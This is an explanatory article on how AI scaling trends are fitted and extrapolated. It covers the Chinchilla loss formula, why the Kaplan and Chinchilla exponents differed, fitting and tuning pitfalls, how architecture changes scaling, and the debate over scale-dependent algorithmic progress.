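# Why AI scaling trends differ between models, and whether existing models can calibrate predictions for new ones

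## What is a scaling trend, and what does extending one require?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to predict text. By 2020, researchers had found that these networks improve in a regular way as developers make them larger, train them on more text and use more computation for training. A scaling trend, or scaling law, is a curve that relates a measure of a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Extending the trend means continuing the curve past the last model anyone has trained and tested to predict how well a bigger one will perform.

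Developers extend scaling trends because full-size experiments cost too much. A lab can usually train a very large model only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) points out, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of text beforehand. Labs therefore train small models and extrapolate. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of the practice, reports that they rely heavily on the results for crucial training decisions. Forecasts also help people who evaluate models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that it had not been clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of text prediction. Of the abilities he expects next, he wrote that "we may not be testing for them today". A forecast made before training,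 or before the slow and expensive tests, gives evaluators time to prepare tests and safeguards.

### Compute, loss and the loss formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training repeatedly adjusts to improve its predictions of the next token. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

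A rule of thumb for training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early and influential study from OpenAI. Running the network forwards on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Running it backwards, to work out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many as the forward run. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so for N parameters and D training tokens

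C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a full count of operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. The rule suits networks that use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so N has to be the number of parameters used per token.

Loss is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. Pretraining loss is this average on text that the developers kept out of training, and its exponential is the perplexity. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, which is about the uncertainty of choosing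 among seven equally likely tokens.

Developers first train a model on raw text, which is called pretraining. They then put it through post-training, which includes instruction tuning (training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (training by reward for success). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, calls loss a good basis for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. He adds that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

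The 2020 trends were plain power laws, in which each doubling of N multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula with a floor under it. It has become the standard form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable, so scaling can't remove it. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The prefactors A and B set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, demonstrated the difference by multiplying every parameter count in the data by a constant and refitting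 the formula. A changed to compensate, while α stayed about the same.

For numbers, the best source is Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted them again, because the original fitting software had stopped too early. They obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Under this fit, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and multiplying them by ten removes about 55%. DeepMind, Hoffmann's laboratory, trained Gopher and Chinchilla with roughly the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the fit gives it a size term of 0.050, a data term of 0.132 and a loss of 2.000. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a size term of 0.081, a data term of 0.075 and a loss of 1.974. The losses differ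 by only 0.026, but Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, and Gopher answered 60.0%.

Hoffmann and colleagues designed Chinchilla by extending a trend. They fitted curves to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, concluded that Gopher was far too large for the compute used to train it, and built a 70-billion-parameter model to test that conclusion. They recommended increasing model size and training data in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size.

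The success depended on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that it bends. When they fitted straight lines separately to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range, the lines gave different projections.

All five fitted numbers belong to one model family, a set of models built by the same recipe that differ only in size and amount of training. Llama 2, which Meta released with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, is an example. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines model families formally and uses the term target model for the model whose performance a forecaster wants to predict. A reference model is an already trained and tested model whose results inform the prediction. It may come from the target's family or from another.

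### Test scores and the log-odds line

Most people care more about whether a model can do a task than about its loss. Developers measure this with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. A score cannot follow a straight line for long because it must stay between 0 and 100%. It tends to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near the top.

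Log-odds straighten the S. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73.1% has +1 and 26.9% has −1. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write the trend for a family f as a straight line on this scale. They apply it to the error rate, which only flips the signs. For the score, with compute measured from a starting point of 10^22 FLOP, it becomes

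log-odds of score = a_f + b_f × log10(C / 10^22)

Here a_f is the intercept, the family's level at the starting point. The slope b_f is how much its log-odds rise for every tenfold increase in compute. Each family has its own pair of values for each benchmark.

A difference in intercept alone is easy to account for. If two families both have a slope of 0.9 and one has an intercept 0.9 higher, that family reaches any given score with a tenth of the compute. Testing one model from each family at the same compute is enough to measure this gap, but it can miss a difference in slope.

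Take two families that both score 26.9% at 10^22 FLOP, with slopes of 0.9 and 0.5. Their intercepts are identical, at −1.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Log-odds, slope 0.9 | Score | Log-odds, slope 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | −1.0 | 26.9% | −1.0 | 26.9% |
| 10^23 | −0.1 | 47.5% | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| 10^24 | 0.8 | 69.0% | 0.0 | 50.0% |
| 10^25 | 1.7 | 84.6% | 0.5 | 62.2% |

A forecaster who has seen only the first row for the slower family and assumes the faster family's slope will predict 84.6% at 10^25 FLOP, but the model will score 62.2%. The error is 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points after one tenfold increase in compute. The slower family would need about 250 times as much compute to reach 84.6%.

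Going from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP is a long extrapolation of three tenfold steps, but training runs of these sizes are ordinary. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the right amount of training compute is roughly 10^22 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 10^25 FLOP for one with 280 billion. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

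The same slope error can also look much smaller in percentage points. After three steps the two lines are 1.2 log-odds apart, which is 22 points in the middle of the scale but near the top might be the difference between 98.2% and 94.3%. Judging forecasts by their error in percentage points makes those on nearly solved benchmarks look very good, even though here one model makes three times as many mistakes as the other.

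Testing a second model from the slower family, at 10^23 FLOP, would show that the borrowed slope is wrong, because the model would score about 38% where the borrowed line gives 47.5%. The forecast would still be uncertain. If the benchmark has 500 independent questions, chance alone moves each of the two scores by about 2 points, and this error grows as the line through two nearby points is extended. At 10^25 FLOP the prediction would be 62%, with a range of about 54% to 70% for one standard error either way.

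Fitting the line also assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100%. On MMLU, random guessing earns 25%, so a score of 26.9% would indicate almost no knowledge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an S-curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling, which requires estimating two more numbers.

### What a forecaster may know about the target

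How much a forecaster has to borrow depends on what anyone has measured so far, and there are four common situations.

In the barest case, the target model exists only as a planned number of parameters, number of tokens and amount of compute, so both level and slope must come from other models. For this case, Zhang and colleagues use thousands of public models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at a given pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, their estimates are 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures describe what a very good recipe has achieved with that much compute, so using them to predict a particular new model's score would usually overestimate it.

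Often the developer has also trained smaller models in the target's family. Scaling laws are classically fitted to such models, and the fit gives a level and a slope for the target's own training recipe. The smaller models' loss is not itself a good estimate of the target's. When Choshen and colleagues assumed that the largest model in a family would do no better than the best of the smaller ones, the predicted loss was off by 18% on average. There are also usually few models to fit. Ruan and colleagues note that most scaling fits use only three to five.

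Once training is under way, the developer has checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained target saved during the run. The target's size is fixed, so the term A/N^α is constant and the forecaster only has to extend the curve along D. Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss becomes predictable roughly a third of the way through training. By then the developer has spent about a third of the money, and the forecast covers only loss, with post-training still to come.

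In the last situation, the target model is finished and has scores on some benchmarks but not on others, perhaps because the remaining tests are slow or expensive. The forecaster can then predict the missing scores from the existing ones without knowing how much compute was used to train the model, which some developers keep secret. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how it would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks in many steps. They had fitted the relationship between the two only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The forecaster has to assume that scores on easy and hard tests are related in the target as they were in the earlier models.

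## How much of the difference between published trends is real?

Two research groups can publish different exponents because their models improve at different rates, or because the groups counted parameters differently, tuned their small models badly or fitted different formulas. In the best-studied disagreement, between Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, almost all of the gap came from differences in method.

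### The dispute over model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) both looked for the model size N that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training compute C, and both described it with a power law, N ∝ C^a. Since C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, D then has to grow as C^(1−a). The 2020 estimate of a was 0.73, and the 2022 estimate was about 0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the best model under the 2020 exponent is 155 times larger and trained on 6.5 times as much text, while under the 2022 exponent both grow about 32 times. The 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so the disagreement affected expensive training runs.

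Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the gap came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. The OpenAI team had used one long schedule for every run, so runs that stopped early never reached the low-rate phase. In 2024 two groups tested this explanation and found it accounts for little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to a difference in how the two teams counted parameters. The OpenAI team left the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of N because the trends then looked cleaner. Pearce and Song estimated that the embedding makes up under 5% of all parameters when the rest of the network has a billion, but half when the rest has 10 million. Because the omitted share shrinks as models grow, leaving it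 out bends the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern when they deliberately corrupted Chinchilla's parameter counts. The results withstood sizable errors, and additive or systematic errors distorted them most.

To see how much bending this causes, Pearce and Song used the loss formula fitted to DeepMind's data to generate artificial training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's size range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they left out the embeddings and refitted the exponent a, they got 0.74 with DeepMind's published coefficients and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Five models this small are weak evidence by themselves, but their results agree with the calculation.

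In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, in over 900 runs. They first imitated the 2020 set-up, then corrected it in steps. The table gives the exponent a after each step.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
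| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The output layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. In the 2020 set-up, the warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Many small models reached their ideal amount of training before it ended. The batch, the amount of text processed per step, was also fixed, at 524,288 tokens, so small models given their ideal amount of training got only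 a few hundred steps.

Each of these choices distorts the results for small models more than for large ones. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest scales and barely changed it at the largest. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had implied, moved the exponent by only about 0.03. With all the corrections, the best number of tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb stayed between 14 and 16 across the whole compute range, compared with 8 to 1,536 in the replication of the 2020 study.

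The two explanations partly overlap. OpenAI measured a as 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 for batch size. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure by OpenAI's counting method and the small scale of its experiments. Porian and colleagues start from the raw figure and also need warm-up and tuning to explain it. Both explanations leave very little room for a real difference between OpenAI's models and DeepMind's.

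Differences attributed to data may also come from how the models were trained. The AI developer DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the text's quality. Porian and colleagues measured 0.518 on the same dataset, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.54. They suspect that the dataset was so small that DeepSeek's runs repeated it.

### The floor and the exponent

The two original studies also disagreed about how fast loss falls when compute is allocated optimally. OpenAI's exponent was 0.057, while DeepMind's formula implies 0.155 with the published coefficients and 0.178 with the corrected ones, about three times as steep. OpenAI's formula has no floor E. When Pearce and Song fitted a curve without a floor to data generated from DeepMind's formula, for small models and excluding embeddings, the exponent fell to between 0.066 and 0.069.

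*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. If the loss has a floor E, the line is straight only after subtracting E, and E is a guess until the curve begins to flatten. For example, suppose the true curve is L = 1.8 + x^(−0.18), where x is compute as a multiple of the smallest run. Someone measures the loss perfectly at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, assumes a value for E, and fits a straight line to log(L − E).

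| Assumed floor E | Fitted exponent | Largest miss on the four runs | Predicted loss at x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.043 | 1.536 |
| 1.7 | 0.151 | 0.012 | 1.835 |
| 1.8 (true) | 0.180 | 0 | 1.883 |
| 1.9 | 0.226 | 0.023 | 1.941 |

If the loss floor is wrong by 0.1, about 6%, the fitted exponent can shift from 0.18 to as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.23. The resulting curves still pass within 0.01 to 0.02 of every measurement, and imperfect tuning easily hides errors that small. When extrapolated a thousandfold beyond the data, they miss by about 0.05, roughly twice the difference in fitted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. The curve fitted without a floor predicts a loss below the true floor, which no model could reach.

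Fits to DeepMind's runs show the same trade-off. DeepMind's published fit has a floor of 1.693 and a data prefactor B of 411, while the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues has 1.817 and 2,085. The two fits give losses of 1.92 and 1.97 for Chinchilla. DeepMind's published error bars were too narrow to reflect this uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have needed over 600,000 experiments, and DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500.

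The choice of which models to train can leave the coefficients undetermined too. Many developers give every model the same number of tokens per parameter, k. Then D = kN, and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

In the corrected Chinchilla fit, α and β are nearly equal, so the last two terms have almost the same shape. The data then determine little more than their sum, and a large A with a small B fits about as well as the reverse. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits to runs of this kind predicted the loss of models with other ratios of tokens to parameters poorly, with an average R² (1 is perfect) of 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. In 183 of the 900 fits of Kaplan's formula, the software moved only the exponents and left both prefactors at their starting guesses, so those prefactors can't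 be used to compare model families.

A close fit does not show that a formula is right. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that combines parts of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's, using the same training runs. Both fit with an R² above 0.99, but when they are extended to bigger models, the Chinchilla formula's error is about three times as large as the other's. At the most distant test points, the two do about equally badly.

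### What published studies leave out

Readers usually can't check for such errors. Li and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on scaling trends, 45 of which fit a quantified law. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 share analysis code, and 17 provide scores or checkpoints. Fifteen don't explain how they counted compute or parameters, the choice on which OpenAI and DeepMind had differed. Most did not meaningfully validate their law, and only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

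Li and colleagues then tested the choices on their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the recovered Chinchilla data, and the runs of Porian and colleagues. Every choice they varied changed the fitted law. Using one learning rate for all model sizes or dropping the models above about 100 million parameters changed it dramatically. The choice of error measure mattered less, though the recommended amounts of data still varied widely.

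Two of their results especially complicate comparisons of exponents. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum at large scale was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. The range of experiments therefore largely determined the answer. The fit also depended on where the fitting software started its search. On the Chinchilla data, starting from DeepMind's published coefficients returned almost the same coefficients, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit elsewhere.

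### Tuning small models

Results like these led many researchers to distrust trends from small models altogether. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, instead blame insufficient tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted trends to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million for validation, and kept models of 268 million for the final test.

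The main experiment varied how many random combinations of settings were tried at each scale before the best was kept. With 4 combinations there was no visible trend to fit, and with 16 the trend was too noisy to estimate reliably. With 64 the trend was clear but extrapolated weakly, and only 256 gave an accurate scaling law. Every version was scored against the best results from the entire search, so the smaller searches couldn't look good by being tested on equally badly tuned models.

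Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would all miss that range 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% of the time at the larger. Small models therefore tend to look worse than they are, by amounts that vary with size. Getting within that range is also far from enough to estimate an exponent precisely, because at about four characters per token, 0.1 bits per character is a difference of nearly 0.3 in loss per token, about ten times the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

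Lourie and colleagues also estimate how many settings effectively matter, and find that this number falls to one as models grow. By their formula, the expected tuning error after M random runs shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of settings. Doubling the runs cuts the error to a quarter when γ = 1, but only to 71% when γ = 4. Thorough tuning is practical at small sizes because a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

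Lourie and colleagues seem to contradict the 2024 studies on two points, but the studies measured different things. Lourie and colleagues tracked how well a curve predicts loss, while Porian and colleagues tracked the best model size for a given amount of compute. Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable law from each of six ways of counting parameters, and they found that decaying the learning rate cut the error on the test size by 98%. Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered the loss substantially but had little effect on the best model size. A choice of method can therefore matter a lot for one exponent and hardly at all for another.

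Long extrapolations are unreliable even with good tuning. The fitted law held over roughly a tenfold increase in model size. But when Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, the fitted curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because the estimated floor varied widely between samples. They warn that comparing two models far beyond the data eventually means comparing two unreliable estimates of the floor. When they compared two placements of the normalization layers, the one predicted to do better at large scale depended on whether both fits were required to share one floor.

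### Checks before treating two exponents as different

Papers use similar symbols for different things, so it helps to check what each exponent describes before comparing values. If α and β are both 0.35, the Chinchilla formula implies that optimal loss falls with compute at an exponent of αβ/(α + β) = 0.175, so one paper's 0.35 and another's 0.175 may describe the same trend.

Then come the questions about method:

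- Did both studies count embeddings and the output layer in the same way? The smaller the models, the more this matters.
- Did both include a floor, and how far apart are the two floors? If they differ by 0.1, the exponents can differ by a quarter with no difference between the models.
- How many settings did each study try at its smallest size? A handful of tries at 4 million parameters is too few, and copying the best settings from the largest model is worse.
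- Do the runs cover several ratios of tokens to parameters, and do the two studies cover similar ranges of compute? A floorless exponent measured at small scale will not match one measured where the loss is flattening.
- Do the error bars include the fitting choices and the scatter between runs that differ only in random seed? If they cover only the final curve fit, overlap is too easy to rule out.

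The most direct test is to fit both sets of raw losses with the same procedure, loss floor and counting conventions, and see whether the exponents still differ. Where only the coefficients are public, it is safer to compare the losses the two curves predict, within the range both studies covered, than the coefficients themselves. The two fits to DeepMind's data predict losses for Chinchilla within 3% of each other, although their values of the coefficient B differ fivefold.

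## How does architecture change the trend?

An architecture is a network's design, meaning the kinds of layers it contains and how they connect. A new architecture that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, such as half for both small and large models, shifts only the intercept of the trend. The proportion saved can also grow or shrink with scale, which changes the slope, and a test at one scale can miss that change.

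Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old design needs compute C to reach some loss, the new design needs C/f(C). Suppose the loss above the floor is p/C^a for the old design and q/C^b for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (p/q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every amount of compute. When b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. Below some amount of compute, the gain is less than 1, so the two curves cross and the new design is worse for small models.

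### Ten architectures at up to five sizes

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), an early controlled study from Google, trained over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. It compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with a range of alternatives. A Transformer's attention layers let each token draw on the other tokens in the text. The alternatives included versions that reuse the same layers several times, a mixture-of-experts version called Switch, a version called Performer that approximates attention with less computation, and networks that replace attention with simpler operations. Every model trained for 524,288 steps on the same web text, then for 100,000 more on language-understanding benchmarks.

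For the standard Transformer, pretraining loss fell by 0.54 for each tenfold increase in the operations needed to process a text. The other slopes were lower, at 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer, whose layout came from an automated search, 0.25 for Performer and 0.08 for ALBERT, which reuses one layer throughout. The standard Transformer had the best slope without always having the best score, so the leading design changed with scale. The scores on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, include several changes of order:

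| Size | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated Transformer | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 48.8 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 51.1 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 53.4 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 52.4 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 | – |

Some of these crossings are weak evidence. The Evolved Transformer's early leads are under one point, and its small version used 14% more operations than the standard one. The gated version, which adds a multiplicative filter to some layers, falls four points behind at the large size and leads again at XL, so noise probably shifts individual results by several points. Performer's failure is much clearer, since it gained 3.6 points between the tiny and large sizes while the standard Transformer gained 21.4.

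The slopes also depend on how Tay and colleagues enlarged each design. They warn that they scaled the largest Switch model badly, and it did worse than the second largest. A line through the four smaller Switch models has a slope of about 0.5, close to the standard Transformer's, compared with the published slope of 0.23. Because every model trained for the same number of steps, all the slopes describe growth in model size alone.

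Architecture also changed how well models with the same pretraining loss performed on a later benchmark. The large standard Transformer, the XL Funnel Transformer (which shortens the text as it passes through the layers) and the XL MLP-Mixer (which has no attention in the part that reads the input) all reached a pretraining loss of 1.61, but scored 78.3, 68.0 and 58.9 respectively on SuperGLUE. Smaller design changes may affect this relationship less. When Lourie and colleagues moved the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a workable range, accuracy on several easy benchmarks followed the same curve against loss in both designs. Architecture also barely alters how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another.

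### The Transformer and the LSTM

Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the best losses and fitted a power law to the result. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

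With these exponents, the formula for f(C) gives a gain that grows as C^0.28, or about 1.9 times for every tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the lines, they estimate a gain of 77 at the compute of 2017 models and 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their compute figure for 2023. The estimate of 352 is for Transformers sized by the 2020 OpenAI rule.

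The choice of loss floor can distort exponents badly, but it matters little here because the losses are far above it. The length of the extrapolation is a bigger worry. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating four or five orders of magnitude beyond them. Including the other changes they studied, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360 times, not counting better data or tokenization. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, that total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

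The gap might shrink with better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each size but kept the batch size fixed, which is a narrow search for such small models, and they acknowledge that broader searches could improve the LSTM's trend. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article from Epoch AI, accepts the direction of the result but questions how far it extends. It argues that if gains depend on scale, the degree of dependence might also change with scale.

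An earlier statistical study of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found instead that changes in exponents had contributed a negligible amount. The fitted rates of change were about 0.001 to 0.01. But the exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer differ by only 0.026, so a change that looks negligible can alter the compute needed by a factor of hundreds. According to Epoch AI, methods based on published models either assume constant gains or have too little good data to detect changing ones. Even a small controlled experiment is better evidence on this point.

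Most changes made to the Transformer since 2017 look much more like constant savings. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of them together, including the activation function and the method of marking each token's position, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. They treat the two exponents as the same. If the difference were real, the savings would grow by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.8 over six such increases.

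Multiplying the savings from separate changes also doesn't reliably give their combined saving. Measured one at a time, the four changes should have saved a factor of 3.55 together, but the curves fitted to the complete designs differed by a factor of only 1.33. Comparing individual training runs gave 2.7, so the size of the shortfall depends on the method. A forecaster who multiplies the published gains for every new component will usually overestimate the total saving.

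### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, unlike in ordinary "dense" models. Gundlach and colleagues assumed, based on published comparisons, a training gain of about 2x over dense models at every scale. They did not test this assumption, because routing tokens and balancing the load between experts are hard to get right in small models.

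Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that this figure is too low and that the gain grows with compute. It cites two scaling studies of mixture-of-experts models, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The gain rose with compute in both studies, but they disagree on its size, since the larger estimate is for a hundredth of the compute.

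The results of Tay and colleagues allow a rough check. To match the loss of the four smaller Switch models, a standard Transformer would have needed about 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.9 times as many operations, from smallest to largest. For the badly scaled XL model, the figure is 0.7. The rise with size fits Forethought's view, and the values fit Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of about 2. However, the four models span only a sevenfold range of compute, and the XL result shows that a poorly chosen number of experts can eliminate the gain.

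State-space models, such as Mamba, are a third option. Like an LSTM, they carry a fixed-size summary of the text forward, but they train much faster because the computation runs in parallel. Neither Tay and colleagues nor Gundlach and colleagues included them. The LSTM's shallow slope and Performer's poor scaling can't substitute for the missing results, because the three designs differ too much, even though all of them avoid the full attention computation. Predicting how a large state-space model will perform therefore requires results from smaller ones in the same family.

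### What a small test would miss

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, November 2026), Tom Davidson uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Davidson supposes that a mixture-of-experts design has a gain of 1.1 over a dense one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP. If the gain follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, its value midway, at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, is the square root of 1.1 × 4, or about 2.1. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.3. The table extends the same line down to 10^18 FLOP.

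| Compute of the dense model (FLOP) | Gain from the new design |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.66 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 |
| 3 × 10^22 | 2.1 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 |

At 10^18 FLOP the new design needs about 1.5 times as much compute as the old one, so a researcher would probably drop it. The curves cross at around 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP the new design is ahead, but under the corrected Chinchilla fit its 1.1-fold compute gain lowers the loss by only about 0.012, which is half the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla and small enough for slightly worse tuning to hide.

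Suppose a developer still relies on the small test and assumes a constant gain of 1.1. To match a dense model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the developer would plan to use 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the new design, when 2.5 × 10^24 would be enough. On a log scale, the extra compute is about 0.56 of a tenfold increase. If scores rise by 0.9 log-odds per tenfold increase, a model predicted to score 50% would score about 62%.

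### How companies measure progress

Davidson uses these numbers in a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", in which software improvements speed up further improvements without more computing hardware. In many models of this process, an explosion requires a high enough ratio, r, of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to the growth rate of research effort. If a company discovers a design at 10^22 FLOP and measures its benefit years later at 10^25 FLOP, part of the measured gain comes from the extra compute, so the estimate of r is too high.

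Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the bias is small, because AI companies probably compare models made only a short time apart. In another invented example, a company trains a 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and a 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company records a gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it would have to train the 2026 design with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5. On the mixture-of-experts curve above, tripling the compute raises the gain by only 13%, while a thousandfold increase from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP more than doubles it.

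Davidson's argument depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it. Epoch AI is more pessimistic. It argues from the same evidence on scale dependence that existing estimates of r credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up a few older inventions, so holding compute fixed would slow progress considerably. Davidson's point about short intervals does not answer this objection, because the estimates rest on models published over many years, during which the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year.

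A separate objection, which more frequent measurement would not address, is that researchers need large experiments to find the most valuable designs at all. Josephson (2025) argues this in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI. Davidson had earlier replied to this kind of argument that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than outside researchers can afford.

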